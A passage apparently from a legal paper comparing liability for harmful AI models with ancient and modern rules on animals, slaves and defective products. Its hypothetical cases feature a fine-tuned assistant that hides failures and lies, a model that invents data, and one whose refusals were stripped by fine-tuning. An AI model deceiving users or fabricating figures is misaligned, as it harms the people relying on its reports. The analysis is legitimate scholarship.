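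But the answer depends on what the assistant is compared with. Under the Act, a species includes any sub-species or variety. Suppose the fine-tuner in Case 1 sells its assistant to ten thousand firms. These copies might count as a variety in which deceiving people is normal at all times. The trait would then fail the abnormality condition, like the weight of the cow, and a fault present in every copy at all times would not lead to liability. The rule for dangerous species prevents the worst results of this kind with animals, and a law for AI would need a similar rule.

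The likely severity of the damage would be a better test of which models are dangerous than domestication. People use general chatbots every day, so these would count as domesticated however much harm they could do, while an obscure model for grading timber might not. A legislator could also list the dangerous kinds, as Parliament has done with wild animals whose keepers need a licence and insurance. Models that someone has altered to stop them refusing requests, like the one in Case 3, would be obvious candidates for the list.

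### What the keeper has to know

If most models count as tame, victims will have to prove that the keeper knew of the fault, and keepers will have a reason not to find out, as owners would under the noxal rule. In the earlier example, a test costs 5,000 euros and cuts the chance of a 180,000-euro loss from 10 to 5 per cent. Suppose it does so by revealing a fault that the keeper can partly repair. Under strict liability, a keeper pays an average of 18,000 euros without the test and 14,000 with it, including the test itself, so testing saves money. If only keepers who know of the fault are liable, a keeper who tests still pays an average of 14,000, but one who never tests pays nothing.

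English law reduces this problem because, as the High Court noted, knowing that the species has the trait is enough, even if the keeper doesn't know that this particular animal has it. However, the keeper must know of a tendency to cause the kind of harm that occurred.

In Case 2, the result then depends on how one describes the trait. Most people who use language models at work know that they sometimes invent facts, but nobody knew that this one would make up temperatures when the software wouldn't accept a blank. The general description seems closer to how judges treat horses. Nobody found out what had frightened the horses in Devon, and their owners were liable because they knew how frightened horses behave.

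Under the Act, each keeper is judged by what it or its own employees knew, so a fault known only to the pretrainer would not make the deployer liable. If the pretrainer publishes a list of known faults, every deployer that reads the list then has the knowledge that can make it liable. Publishing the list does not protect the pretrainer if it is still a keeper, because it also knew about the faults.

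The Act is harder to apply to automated monitoring. If a host's software flags a deceptive conversation and no employee reads the alert, it is doubtful that anybody knew, on the wording of the Act. A modern law should treat a stored alert as knowledge.

### Who keeps a hosted model

Under section 6(3) of the Act, a keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession. The head of a household also answers for an animal that belongs to a child under sixteen. An animal can therefore have several keepers. Lowri's owner was paying someone else to look after the animal in its retirement, and accepted that she was still a keeper.

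One keeper can sue another. Mulheron gives the example of a horse that bolted from an approaching tractor and threw the woman who regularly exercised it for its owner. She died two days later. The court held that she was also a keeper, but that her estate could still sue the owner. By the same reasoning, a deployer harmed by a hosted model could sue the host even if both were keepers.

The Act's definition of a keeper fits hosted models badly. The host possesses the weights and often owns them, while the deployer usually does neither. Read literally, the definition would leave out the company that chose the model's job, instructions and tools.

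French law has a more suitable definition. Delebecque explains in *La responsabilité civile* that, since a 1941 decision about a stolen car, the custodian of a thing has been whoever has its use, direction and control. French courts have held, in cases about a lawnmower and a loaded gun, that an owner who lets someone else use a thing remains its custodian if he can still control how they use it. A deployer has the use and direction of a hosted model, but the host can still filter the model's output or cut off access to it. There is therefore a case for treating each as the custodian, although French courts normally look for only one.

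Some French writers deal with this by dividing custody in two. The owner has custody of the thing's behaviour, and the manufacturer keeps custody of its structure. The courts used this idea in 1975 in a case about an exploding bottle of fizzy water.

In *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), a bottle of cider exploded in a shop and injured an employee. She sued the cider's supplier, which tried to pass the claim on to the bottle's manufacturer and the distributor. The appeal court rejected her claim because only she had seen the bottle explode on its own. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that decision, holding that the bottle was dangerous in itself and so she did not have to prove that nothing outside it had caused the explosion. According to a note to the English translation, if nobody can establish the exact cause, the courts presume a defect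 in the thing and hold the custodian of its structure responsible.

That presumption would help someone who cannot show why a model misbehaved. Dividing custody is harder, because a learned disposition lies in the model's structure. In Case 2, the tendency to invent figures is in the weights, but the deployer banned blanks, and the medicines would not have spoiled without both the tendency and the ban.

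French law has also moved away from the distinction. The courts refused to apply it to cigarettes in 2003, and some writers have thought it obsolete since a 1998 law on defective products. The French Ministry of Justice's *Reform Bill on Civil Liability* (2017) would limit the custodian's strict liability to "corporeal things", so it would not cover a file of weights.

German law distinguishes the keeper of an animal from anyone who agrees by contract to supervise it. According to LawEuro's translation of the German Civil Code, section 833 makes keepers liable without proof of fault. But the keeper of a domestic animal that serves his work or livelihood is not liable if he took reasonable care, or if such care would not have prevented the damage. Section 834 makes the contractual supervisor liable too, unless he took reasonable care.

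A model's host might count as its keeper, and a deployer that had promised to check the model's output might count as its supervisor. But nearly every commercial model is used for business, so the exception for working animals would cover most of them. Strict liability would apply mainly to hobbyists, who are often the least able to pay.

Section 833 also covers only death, injury and damage to property. The wholesaler's medicines in Case 2 would qualify, but the lost refund in Case 1 and the lost orders in Case 3 would not. Mulheron lists much the same limits under the English Act. A law for AI would have to cover purely financial loss, the main kind of harm a model can do by writing letters and filing forms.

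### Who keeps released weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately is plainly the keeper of that copy. It is less clear whether the company that released the weights also remains a keeper. In Roman law, the owner of a bear stopped being liable as soon as it escaped. According to the Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany*, German law holds people who release animals into the wild liable until the animals are truly free-living. Under the English Act, someone who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until another person takes over.

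The English rule would work well for a forgotten AI agent that is still sending emails from a rented server, because whoever last ran it would have to pay. It would help less against a company that releases weights, since each person who downloads them becomes the keeper of a new copy. It would be strange if the company became the keeper of every copy because its licence said it owned the rights in them.

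Stone and Stone's *Python Hunting* compares abandoned machines controlled by AI with the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes, which multiplied and devastated the local wildlife, and nobody knows whom to sue. The paper discusses licences, tags for individual systems and switches that shut them down. A tag might help identify the last keeper, but the fine-tuner in Case 3 could probably have removed it along with the refusals.

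### Putting someone in the keeper's place

Writers who compare AI with animals disagree about who the keeper is. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. These activities are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful, so Weil thinks the developer should be strictly liable.

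*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting the Animals Act to treat the user of an AI agent as its keeper. The user would be liable if he knew that the agent was a "dangerous species", for example because it lacked safeguards. This confuses two parts of the Act, since the keeper of a dangerous species is liable even without knowing that it is dangerous. The paper accepts that users would often escape liability if a model misbehaved only occasionally, because they would not know about the danger.

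Pearson (2026) would protect end users with a "negligence shield", on the ground that AI models are too complex and unpredictable. This is persuasive for someone using a chatbot at home, but less so for the cold store in Case 2, a business that left a model in charge of medicines for a whole weekend.

A more general objection is that the keeper of a model seldom shaped it. The bookkeeping firm in Case 1 did nothing to make its assistant deceptive. This has never been a defence for keepers of animals. The owner of a tiger did not make it fierce, but he pays because he chose to keep it and could have built a better cage. However, a tiger has no manufacturer, so if its keeper does not pay, the victim will probably get nothing. The assistant in Case 1 does have a maker, another company that trained it on misleading letters and then sold it. (Dogs also have breeders and trainers, who come under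 the fourth position.) The objection does not apply to Weil's proposal, because developers do shape their models, but his rule is as much about makers as about keepers.

The remaining argument is about control. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) bases strict liability on the idea that someone creates a source of danger and can control it. A deployer cannot repair the weights, but it can limit the model's tools, check its work and switch it off. In Case 2, a separate alarm or permission to leave a blank would probably have saved the medicines. In Case 1, the firm could have looked for the receipt from the tax office. But if the firm has to check everything the assistant does, it gains little from using it.

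Keepers can also create a danger by the way they keep their animals. Mulheron describes a case in which seven Jack Russell terriers bit a small child more than a hundred times. Experts knew of no similar attack by the breed, but the owner had let the dogs roam as a pack, and the court held him negligent. A deployer that lets several models work together unsupervised may likewise bring out behaviour that none of them shows alone.

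*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) also argues for strict liability, but compares an AI system to an agent or employee rather than an animal. An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if it did not know the employee was dishonest. Under this approach, victims would not have to prove what the keeper knew.

### The outcome in the three cases

Assume that control makes a company a keeper, as ownership and possession do, and that the law covers financial loss.

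The bookkeeping firm, the fine-tuner and the pretrainer are all keepers in Case 1. Under strict liability, the client can claim 180,000 euros from any of them. If keepers are liable only when they knew of the danger, she gets nothing, because nobody knew that the assistant lied outside insurance letters.

In Case 2, the cold store and the pretrainer are keepers. Under strict liability, each is liable for the wholesaler's full loss. If the rule requires knowledge, they are liable only if knowing that language models invent facts is enough.

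In Case 3, the debt collector is the only keeper of its copy. It owes the shop 180,000 euros under strict liability, and also under the knowledge rule if it read the note.

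## The party that changed the behaviour answers

A keeper may have to pay for a dangerous habit that somebody else taught. Roman law let slave owners pass on that kind of loss through the action for corrupting a slave. If an outsider persuaded a slave to steal, run away or falsify the accounts, the owner could sue the outsider for double the loss.

This rule is the closest of the old ones to fine-tuning, because it covers a lasting change for the worse that one person causes in another's behaviour. Most people would probably also say first that whoever caused the change should pay. The rule works well where somebody clearly changed the model, but it leaves the victim with nothing where nobody did. The outcome also depends heavily on what counts as a change, which European regulators measure partly by the amount of computing used to make it.

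### Good slaves and bad ones

Under the praetor's edict, as Ulpian explains it in *The Digest or Pandects*, a defendant was liable only if he acted with malice and either harboured the slave or persuaded him to do something that made the slave worse. Someone who gave bad advice as a joke was not liable, and neither was someone who talked a slave into climbing onto a roof without meaning him any harm, even if the slave fell and died.

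As the jurists understood it, the edict covered a slave's general character as well as particular wrongs. Ulpian's list of what made a slave worse includes theft, flight, magic and going to too many shows. Paul adds extravagance and disobedience, and Gaius adds contempt for the master.

Ulpian holds the defendant liable "whether he made a good slave bad or a bad slave worse". Someone who praised a slave's plan to run away was liable even if the slave had already decided to do it.

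The claim depended on what the defendant had done at the time, so the owner kept it if the slave later died, gained his freedom or went to a new owner. One owner freed his steward and then found that the steward had spent money missing from the accounts on a woman. The jurist Alfenus held that the owner could still sue the woman. By contrast, a noxal claim ended if the slave died before trial. The Roman rule on corruption is better for AI, since a fine-tuner could not escape liability by selling or deleting the model.

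Other features of the action suit AI less well. Few fine-tuners act with the malice it required. The one in Case 1 wanted cheap insurance settlements, which was hard on claimants, but it did not intend to interfere with anyone's tax refund. The action also concerned somebody else's slave, while a fine-tuner usually has the maker's permission and may own the altered weights.

Most importantly, the claim against the corrupter belonged to the slave's owner. A neighbour robbed by a corrupted slave could bring a noxal claim against the owner, who could then sue the corrupter. A modern rule that makes the party who changed a model's behaviour answer to the victim would have to let the victim sue that party directly.

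### What the slave did next

The corrupter owed double the fall in the slave's value. If a slave was worth 100 gold coins while honest and 70 afterwards, the corrupter owed 60. The sum also included whatever the slave took with him when he left, even if he had given it to a third person or used it up.

Ulpian and Paul seem to disagree about the wrongs a slave committed later. In Ulpian's example, someone persuades a slave to deface the notes recording what debtors owe. The corrupter is liable for those notes. If the slave gets into the habit and goes on to steal or deface other documents, the corrupter is not liable for that. Ulpian also agrees with the jurist Neratius that later thefts don't count. (His reason is puzzling. In Scott's translation, he says that the edict's words "embrace all damage", which sounds like a reason for counting them.)

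Paul, however, makes the corrupter pay for harm the slave does to other people. If you persuade my slave to steal from Titius, you owe me what I have to pay Titius, as well as the slave's loss of value. Paul applies the same rule if the slave damages a stranger's property on your advice.

The two jurists can mostly be reconciled. Paul's thief did what the corrupter urged, whereas Ulpian's forger went on to do wrong on his own. On this reading, the corrupter pays for every wrong he urged, whoever suffers it, but pays for the habit only through the fall in the slave's price. One of Paul's examples is harder to fit. If the owner has hired the slave out and owes the hirer money because the slave has got worse, the corrupter must cover that too, though he urged no particular wrong. Perhaps Paul saw this as part of the deterioration, since the hirer got a worse worker than he had paid for. The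 jurists may also have disagreed, and Justinian's compilers left both opinions in.

Ulpian's limit makes some economic sense. Buyers pay less for a thieving slave because they expect to lose money through him. If his future thefts will cost his owner 30 coins on average, his price should fall by about 30, and the owner recovers twice that sum from the corrupter up front. Charging the corrupter again for each theft would make him pay for the same loss a third time. But this reasoning applies only to the owner's losses, because the neighbours the slave later robs receive none of that money.

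Ulpian's limit would exclude much of the harm that matters for AI. In Case 1, nobody taught the model to lie about a tax filing. Ulpian excludes even further forgeries of the same kind, so he would hardly include a lie on a different subject. Yet a habit learned in narrow training can spread to other subjects, and a rule that ignored these later effects would miss the main danger of careless fine-tuning.

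The fall in value is no substitute either. Until somebody noticed the lying, the fine-tuning in Case 1 probably made the model worth more.

### Inciting a dog

Under Roman law, the victim of an animal that someone had incited had to sue the inciter, not the owner. In another part of *The Digest or Pandects*, Ulpian treats such an animal like the horse that kicks because somebody has hurt it.

The jurists disagreed only about the form of the claim. Proculus held that someone who provoked a dog into biting was liable under the *lex Aquilia*, the Roman statute on wrongful damage, even if he was not holding the dog. Julian applied the statute only if the person was holding the dog, and otherwise allowed the victim a claim that the praetor framed to fit the facts. The statute covered carelessness as well as malice.

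Inciting a dog is more like prompting a model than fine-tuning it, because the effect doesn't last. The dog is no more vicious the next day, and a user who tricks a model into writing a libel does not change its weights. A deployer's standing instruction falls somewhere between prompting and fine-tuning, because it does not change the weights but provokes the same behaviour repeatedly. The cold store's ban on blanks in Case 2 was such an instruction.

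Calling the cold store an inciter seems a little harsh, because people who torment dogs usually know what they are doing, and the cold store only wanted temperatures. The wholesaler would have to show that the cold store was careless to forbid blanks. The Roman rule also clears the animal's owner of all liability, which would be too lenient on a host that could have made its model harder to provoke.

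Ulpian also says that when one animal provokes another into doing damage, the claim concerns the animal that provoked it. This rule could be useful where one AI agent instructs a second, which then does the damage.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act sets duties to prevent harm and leaves compensation to other laws. It puts most of these duties on providers, who must document their models and assess the risks. Article 25 sets out when another company takes over a provider's duties for a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants. Hacker and Holweg explain that this happens when the company puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. They think a personnel department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT would become a provider because it uses an ordinary system for a high-risk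 purpose.

A modification to a high-risk system is substantial if the original assessment did not cover it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. But Article 25 does not address fine-tuning a general-purpose model. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, limits a modifier's duties to the changes it made, without specifying when those duties apply.

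The European Commission (2025) tried to settle this in guidelines on general-purpose models. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. As a rough test, the Commission compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original:

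C(modification) > 1/3 × C(original).

Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The amount needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of its weights multiplied by the amount of training data. If the modifier trains the same weights again, the number of weights cancels out, and the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than about a third as much data as the original maker did. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that model size would make no difference.

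Suppose the pretrainer in Case 1 used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the fine-tuner used 10²⁰. The threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, ten thousand times what the fine-tuner used.

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for the rest. If the model in the example belongs to the second group, its threshold drops to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a thirtieth of the earlier figure. A modifier close to the threshold therefore has good reason to ask the pretrainer for the actual number.

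The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test at present. Some heavy retraining could meet it. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that 40 per cent of the computing for OpenAI's o1 model may have gone into training after pretraining. If so, this later training used two thirds as much computing as the pretraining, and an outside company that did the same work would have become a provider.

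It may also be unclear who counts as the modifier. When a customer fine-tunes a model on its maker's computers, the Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding which of them modified it. The pretrainer in Case 1 hosts the weights, so it might count as the modifier even though the fine-tuner chose the misleading letters.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act. A court deciding who should pay damages can therefore ignore the one-third threshold, and probably should, because the threshold was designed to decide who has to do the paperwork. A threshold that companies can calculate in advance is quite reasonable for that purpose, but it is nearly useless for deciding who gave a model a harmful habit.

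### Small changes with large effects

Hacker and Holweg object to relying on the amount of computing alone, even under the AI Act. They were responding to an earlier draft of the threshold, but their main argument also applies to the final version. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways, and a saboteur can do great damage with a few poisoned examples. Removing a model's refusals by altering its weights, as in Case 3, also takes little computing. Other changes, such as connecting a model to a collection of dangerous documents, involve no training.

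They consider treating all fine-tuning as substantial unless the modifier can prove through thorough testing that the risks have not grown. This would follow the logic of the Act, but they think it would overburden small companies. Hacker and colleagues had earlier criticised a Californian proposal that would have counted anyone who spent more than ten million dollars on fine-tuning as a developer. It would have provided certainty, but would not have covered cheap changes that make a model riskier.

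Under Hacker and Holweg's own test, a modifier normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A modifier that uses less must still carry out a "consequence scan", a structured review of who might be affected by the change and how it could go wrong. It also becomes a provider if the scan shows a major new risk.

In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports that happen to include accusations against people at one organisation. The model then falsely accuses somebody else at that organisation of a crime. Hacker and Holweg think a scan would have revealed the danger, because the reports contained personal information that the model might connect wrongly. Well-chosen industrial data would normally pass such a scan.

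This clearly improves on the threshold alone. In Case 1, anyone doing a competent scan would have to ask what else a model might learn from hundreds of letters that mislead their readers. In Case 3, the answer would be obvious, since the change was meant to make the model do what it used to refuse.

The test relies on the modifier to scan its own work, and the modifier takes on more duties if it finds something, so it may prefer not to look very hard. A court would therefore need to consider what a competent scan would have found, regardless of what the modifier recorded.

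Hacker and Holweg also make an exception that seems too generous. They would treat a modification as insubstantial if it reduces several risks and worsens only one, provided that the reduced risks matter most for the model's intended purpose. But a learned disposition can cause harm outside that purpose. For example, a model might become safer at drafting insurance letters but less honest about everything else.

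### Who counts as the manufacturer

The new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, 2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for compensation without proof of fault. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially counts as its manufacturer.

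Under Article 4(18), courts must use the product safety rules' threshold for a substantial modification if there is one. Otherwise, a substantial modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, so a pretrainer's thorough risk assessment could help a fine-tuner escape responsibility. Any pretrainer that releases a model's weights knows that people will try to remove its refusals. If it writes this in its risk assessment, the fine-tuner in Case 3 can argue that the change was foreseen and so was not substantial.

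Hacker and Holweg would avoid this by using the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, arguing that the Act is a product safety law. Every new provider under the Act would then be a new manufacturer under the directive. Using one definition for both laws is sensible if the definition takes account of consequences. But if courts also adopted the Commission's threshold, and decided that anyone below it was not a manufacturer, most fine-tuners would escape product liability however dangerous they had made a model.

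Another difficulty is that the modification must take place outside the original manufacturer's control. Article 4(5) treats a change as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. The pretrainer in Case 1 offers fine-tuning as a service, so it has surely consented to some changes, though perhaps not to this one. If the change was within its control, Article 11(2)(d) prevents the pretrainer from arguing that the fault arose only after it put the model on the market. The fine-tuner could still be liable as a manufacturer if it sells the assistant under its own name.

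Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product it did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a bicycle with new brakes and a cracked frame, but much harder to apply to a model, because fine-tuning may alter every weight a little, and even a small adapter can change how the whole model behaves. The sensible approach would be to treat a behaviour as a part. The fine-tuner in Case 2 would then have a good defence, because it did not affect the model's tendency to invent figures.

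Changing a product also affects how long victims have to sue. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product first goes on the market. Under Article 17(1)(b), the ten years for a substantially modified product start when the modified version becomes available. If a company substantially modifies a 2027 model and releases the new version in 2033, victims can bring claims over the modified model until 2043. As with the Roman action, reselling the model does not change the deadline.

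However, the directive would not cover the three invented victims' losses: a tax refund, a wholesaler's stock of medicines and a shop's orders. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. These victims would have to rely on national law and would usually have to prove negligence.

The directive is also very new. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A correction in the Official Journal's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) applies it to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text. At the beginning of that month, it therefore did not yet govern any model, even in states that had already passed the necessary laws. An older model may come under it later if it is substantially modified,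 because it then counts as a new product.

### A liability rule for fine-tuners

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes the limits of what a model will do, the risks it carries and the tasks it suits.

Zhang proposes basing liability on a party's ability to control the model. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, and liability for the data would be separate. When fine-tuning expands what a model can do, the test would be what was objectively foreseeable. Fine-tuners would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

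This would cover a fine-tuner that was careless but meant no harm, which the Roman action would not. It would also avoid the Commission's mistake of measuring a change mainly by its size. The records would be valuable in themselves, because the client in Case 1 has no other way to learn about the insurance letters.

But a foreseeability test would help the client only if a reasonable fine-tuner could have expected the dishonesty to spread. Otherwise, she would bear the loss, although the fine-tuner caused the change and earned money from it. A strict version of the third position would make the fine-tuner pay in either case. That seems fairer to a victim who had no say in the change, although it may discourage some useful fine-tuning.

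### Releasing what was already there

Fine-tuners have a serious objection to any rule of this kind. A few thousand examples can hardly teach a model to deceive from scratch. If those examples change its behaviour on every subject, the model must have learned most of what it needed before fine-tuning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah similarly propose that later training selects one of the characters a model learned in pretraining. On this view, the pretrainer in Case 1 had already taught the model a deceptive character, and the fine-tuner only selected it.

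Ulpian rejected a similar excuse when he held that someone who praised a slave's plan to run away was liable. Labeo, another jurist in *The Digest or Pandects*, also held that a wrongdoer is not excused because the victim was unusually weak. Someone who lightly strikes a sick slave is liable if the slave dies from it, because a blow that would not harm one man may kill another.

Another problem with the objection is that a model can have the ability to lie without being disposed to. Any model that writes well can write a lie, just as any bookkeeper can falsify an account. The model in Case 1 reported failed uploads before the fine-tuning and hid them afterwards. The fine-tuner caused that change, even if the pretrainer supplied everything that made it possible.

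This reply is less convincing when the fine-tuning was innocent. Labeo's defendant should not have hit anyone, but a company that trains a model on ordinary recipes has done nothing wrong. If that training removes some of the model's safeguards, the pretrainer may be at fault for building them too weakly. Zhang's description of fine-tuning does not settle who is at fault, because a small and harmless change may still have reconfigured the model.

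The Roman measure of damages suggests a compromise. Someone who made a bad slave worse paid for the fall in his value from where it already stood. For AI, suppose the original model hides a failure in 2 out of every 1,000 jobs and the fine-tuned one does so in 20. The fine-tuner's share would be the increase divided by the new rate:

(20 − 2) / 20 = 0.9.

The fine-tuner would bear 162,000 euros of a 180,000-euro loss, and the pretrainer would owe the rest if another rule made it liable. The calculation works only if someone can still test the original model under the same conditions. It also attributes no change to anyone for behaviour that was present from the start, so a fine-tuner that leaves a bad model as bad as it was pays nothing.

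### The outcome in the three cases

Assume that victims can sue directly, that malice is unnecessary and that the later effects of a habit count.

In Case 1, the fine-tuner owes the client 180,000 euros because the original model would have reported the failed upload. Under Ulpian's narrower rule, the fine-tuner would owe nothing.

In Case 2, nobody changed the model's tendency to invent figures. The fine-tuner left it alone, and the deployer only triggered it. So the wholesaler gets no compensation, unless a court treats the ban on blanks as careless incitement and makes the cold store pay.

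In Case 3, the fine-tuner removed the refusals, so it owes the shop 180,000 euros. The shop recovers nothing, because nobody can trace the fine-tuner and the debt collector used the altered model without having altered it.

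## The original maker or seller answers

The fourth position is that the company that first made or sold the model should answer for its harmful behaviour. A rule that holds only whoever changed the model responsible gives the wholesaler in Case 2 nothing, because the model invented temperatures due to a tendency that nobody had changed since pretraining.

Roman sellers of slaves had to answer for some faults even if they had never noticed them. American courts have been far more lenient towards people who sell or give away a dog that later bites. Most of the reasons for that leniency don't apply to an AI developer, which shaped the model and often still controls it. But a developer can fairly object to paying for everything people do with a general-purpose model, so the case for holding it responsible is strongest for faults the model already had when the developer supplied it.

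### What a Roman seller had to declare

Under an edict that survives in *The Digest or Pandects*, the aediles, who policed Rome's markets, required anyone selling a slave to declare any disease or defect. The seller also had to say whether the slave was a runaway, habitually wandered off, or carried unpaid liability for harm he had done, because noxal claims for such harm followed the slave to his buyer. If the seller kept quiet, the buyer could make him take the slave back.

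Ulpian writes that the seller was liable even if he had not known, because a seller can easily find out about such things and it makes no difference to the buyer whether the seller was ignorant or cunning. The point about the buyer applies equally well to AI. It is less clear that a pretrainer can easily find out, since the one in Case 2 tested its model and missed the tendency. Still, it could have added a test that did not allow "I don't know" as an answer far more easily than its customers could.

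Most faults of the mind fell outside this strict rule. Pomponius reports that some jurists excluded gamblers, drunkards, gluttons, impostors, liars and quarrelsome slaves from it. He explains that running away and wandering are also faults of the mind, but the edict covered them only because the aediles had named them. For other faults of the mind, the buyer could return the slave only if the seller had said the fault was absent. If the seller had knowingly concealed it, the buyer could sue on the contract of sale. Some jurists treated animals the same way and did not count a habit of kicking as a defect.

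Roman law was therefore lenient about the habits that cause the most trouble in AI. In Case 1, the fine-tuner didn't know that the assistant it sold lies, so under Roman law the bookkeeping firm would have no claim unless the fine-tuner had promised an honest assistant. Modern legislators need not copy the distinction between body and mind, which makes little sense for a list of weights. The more useful idea is a short list of faults for which sellers are always liable, combined with a duty to be honest about the rest. Hiding failures and inventing data would be good candidates for the list.

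Each fault on the list would need a definition, and the jurists found even "runaway" difficult to define. A slave who hid in his master's house until he could escape was a runaway. One who hid until his master's temper had cooled was not, and neither was one who fled from a fire or a cruel teacher. The jurists judged by the slave's intent, but a court would do better to judge a model by how it behaves across many situations. The pretrainer in Case 2 might compare its model to the slave who fled the fire, because the model invented figures only when it had no other way to complete the table. But forms that reject blanks are much more common than house fires, so the model would probably invent figures often.

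A company may also believe that it has trained a fault away. According to Pomponius, a slave who had fully recovered from a disease counted as never having been ill. The jurist Caelius was stricter about running away, and held that a slave who fled and then changed his mind was still a runaway. The stricter rule suits AI, because later fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. A buyer who plans to train the model further needs to know what an earlier version did.

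Sellers did not have to mention a fault that anyone could see, such as blindness. That exception would not cover the tendency in Case 2, which even the pretrainer's tests had missed.

The edict protected only the buyer, mainly by letting him return the slave. Under the same rule, the cold store in Case 2 might get its subscription fee back, but the wholesaler, who bought no model, would get nothing. A modern rule would have to let outsiders sue the seller for the harm itself. People bitten by dogs have asked American courts for a similar right.

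### Dogs that bite after a transfer

Dog Bite Law's *Seller liability for dog bites*, a lawyer's guide, explains that former owners are not normally liable for what a dog does after they pass it to someone else. The exceptions are former owners who keep some interest in the dog, misrepresent its temperament or promise that it will do no harm.

The sellers in a South Dakota case had been honest. Gary and Anna Stuard sold a five-year-old Labrador for 50 dollars to a man who wanted a hunting dog for his father. They told him that it had once jumped up on one of their children and was protective of their porch. Nine days later it bit the buyer's sister. Timm (2002), in *Blaha v. Stuard*, held for the state's Supreme Court that the Stuards owed nothing. They no longer possessed the dog, they had passed on what they knew, and they had promised only that it was a good retriever. Nor were they liable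 as sellers of a defective product, because living creatures keep developing and so have no fixed nature. (Courts in some other states disagree. One in New York treated a diseased hamster as a product.)

Owners who gave no warning about a dog have also done surprisingly well in court. In *Bates v. Constable* (2004), a New York decision reproduced on animallaw.info, a man gave a rottweiler to someone who passed it on to his father. It bit the father the next day. The father alleged that the first owner knew the dog was vicious, knew where it was going and warned nobody. The judge thought the son might have had a right to a warning, which would have been easy to give. But the first owner had no relationship with the father and no remaining control over the dog. The judge also asked why, if the duty reached a second recipient, it should not extend "to three, five or ten".

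Johnson (2005) gave a similar answer for the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Coogle v. Jahangard*. The Jahangard family kept a golden retriever that a friend had found, and after three years they gave it to another man. Some months later it badly bit an 11-year-old boy on the face. The new owner testified that the family admitted after the attack to an earlier bite, which the family denied. The court held that even if the dog had bitten before, no law required the family to tell him. It also doubted that a warning would have helped, because the new owner had kept the dog after it nipped another child.

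In the New York Appellate Division case *Tighe v. North Shore Animal League America* (2016), an animal shelter warned Alice Tighe that her new dog was possessive about food, but there was evidence that a previous adopter had returned it for biting someone in the face. After two months the dog bit Tighe's hand, putting her in hospital, and seven weeks later it bit her face. The court quoted an older New York rule that someone who hands over an animal must disclose any viciousness that they know of or could discover with reasonable care. The parties in *Bates* had told the judge that they could find no New York authority on the question. Tighe still lost, because she knew of the danger herself by the time of the second bite.

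None of these decisions depended on who had bred or trained the dog. In *Barkosky v. Weber's Training School* (2023), a case before the New Jersey Appellate Division, the supplier had boarded and trained a rottweiler called Blaze for ten months before the Barkosky family adopted him. Two days after he came home, he attacked their son. The parents allege that the school said he was good with children, concealed his dangerous behaviour and never gave him a professional temperament test. The school denies all of this. The court held only that the school could seek a contribution from the parents, since New Jersey law makes owners strictly liable for bites. It did not decide whether the school must pay. Blaze had also had previous owners, so the school was not the only one to have shaped his behaviour.

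### How far the dog cases apply

The South Dakota court's main reason for treating dogs differently from products doesn't fit most models. A Labrador keeps learning in its new home, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. A deployer's instructions may bring out different behaviour, as in Case 2, but the model already had that tendency when the pretrainer supplied it. Case 1 is closer to the Labrador, because the original model was honest and changed after the pretrainer supplied it.

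The New York judge's concern about control also applies less to a pretrainer that hosts its model, because it can correct the model or cut off access. That makes it more like a landlord than a former dog owner. The judge mentioned a case in which a landlord who knew about a tenant's vicious dog had to take reasonable care to protect outsiders. By that reasoning, a host that knew its model hid failures would have a duty to the bookkeeping firm's client, although she had never heard of the host.

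The law on manufactured goods long ago dealt with his worry about the third, fifth or tenth owner. The Georgia court pointed out that manufacturers must warn users of dangers even when they have no contract with them. A developer that counts as a manufacturer therefore can't avoid this duty by selling through a chain of other companies.

A duty to warn only the next owner also encourages people to pass dogs along. Dog Bite Law describes "dog laundering", in which rescue groups move a dog from one to another until its record of attacks disappears. Each new group can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Models also change names and owners, and a pretrainer's warning to the next company may never reach the one after that. Ulpian's strict rule avoids this by making the last seller liable whatever it knew, which gives it a reason to ask the company before it about faults.

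### Google as the maker of a component

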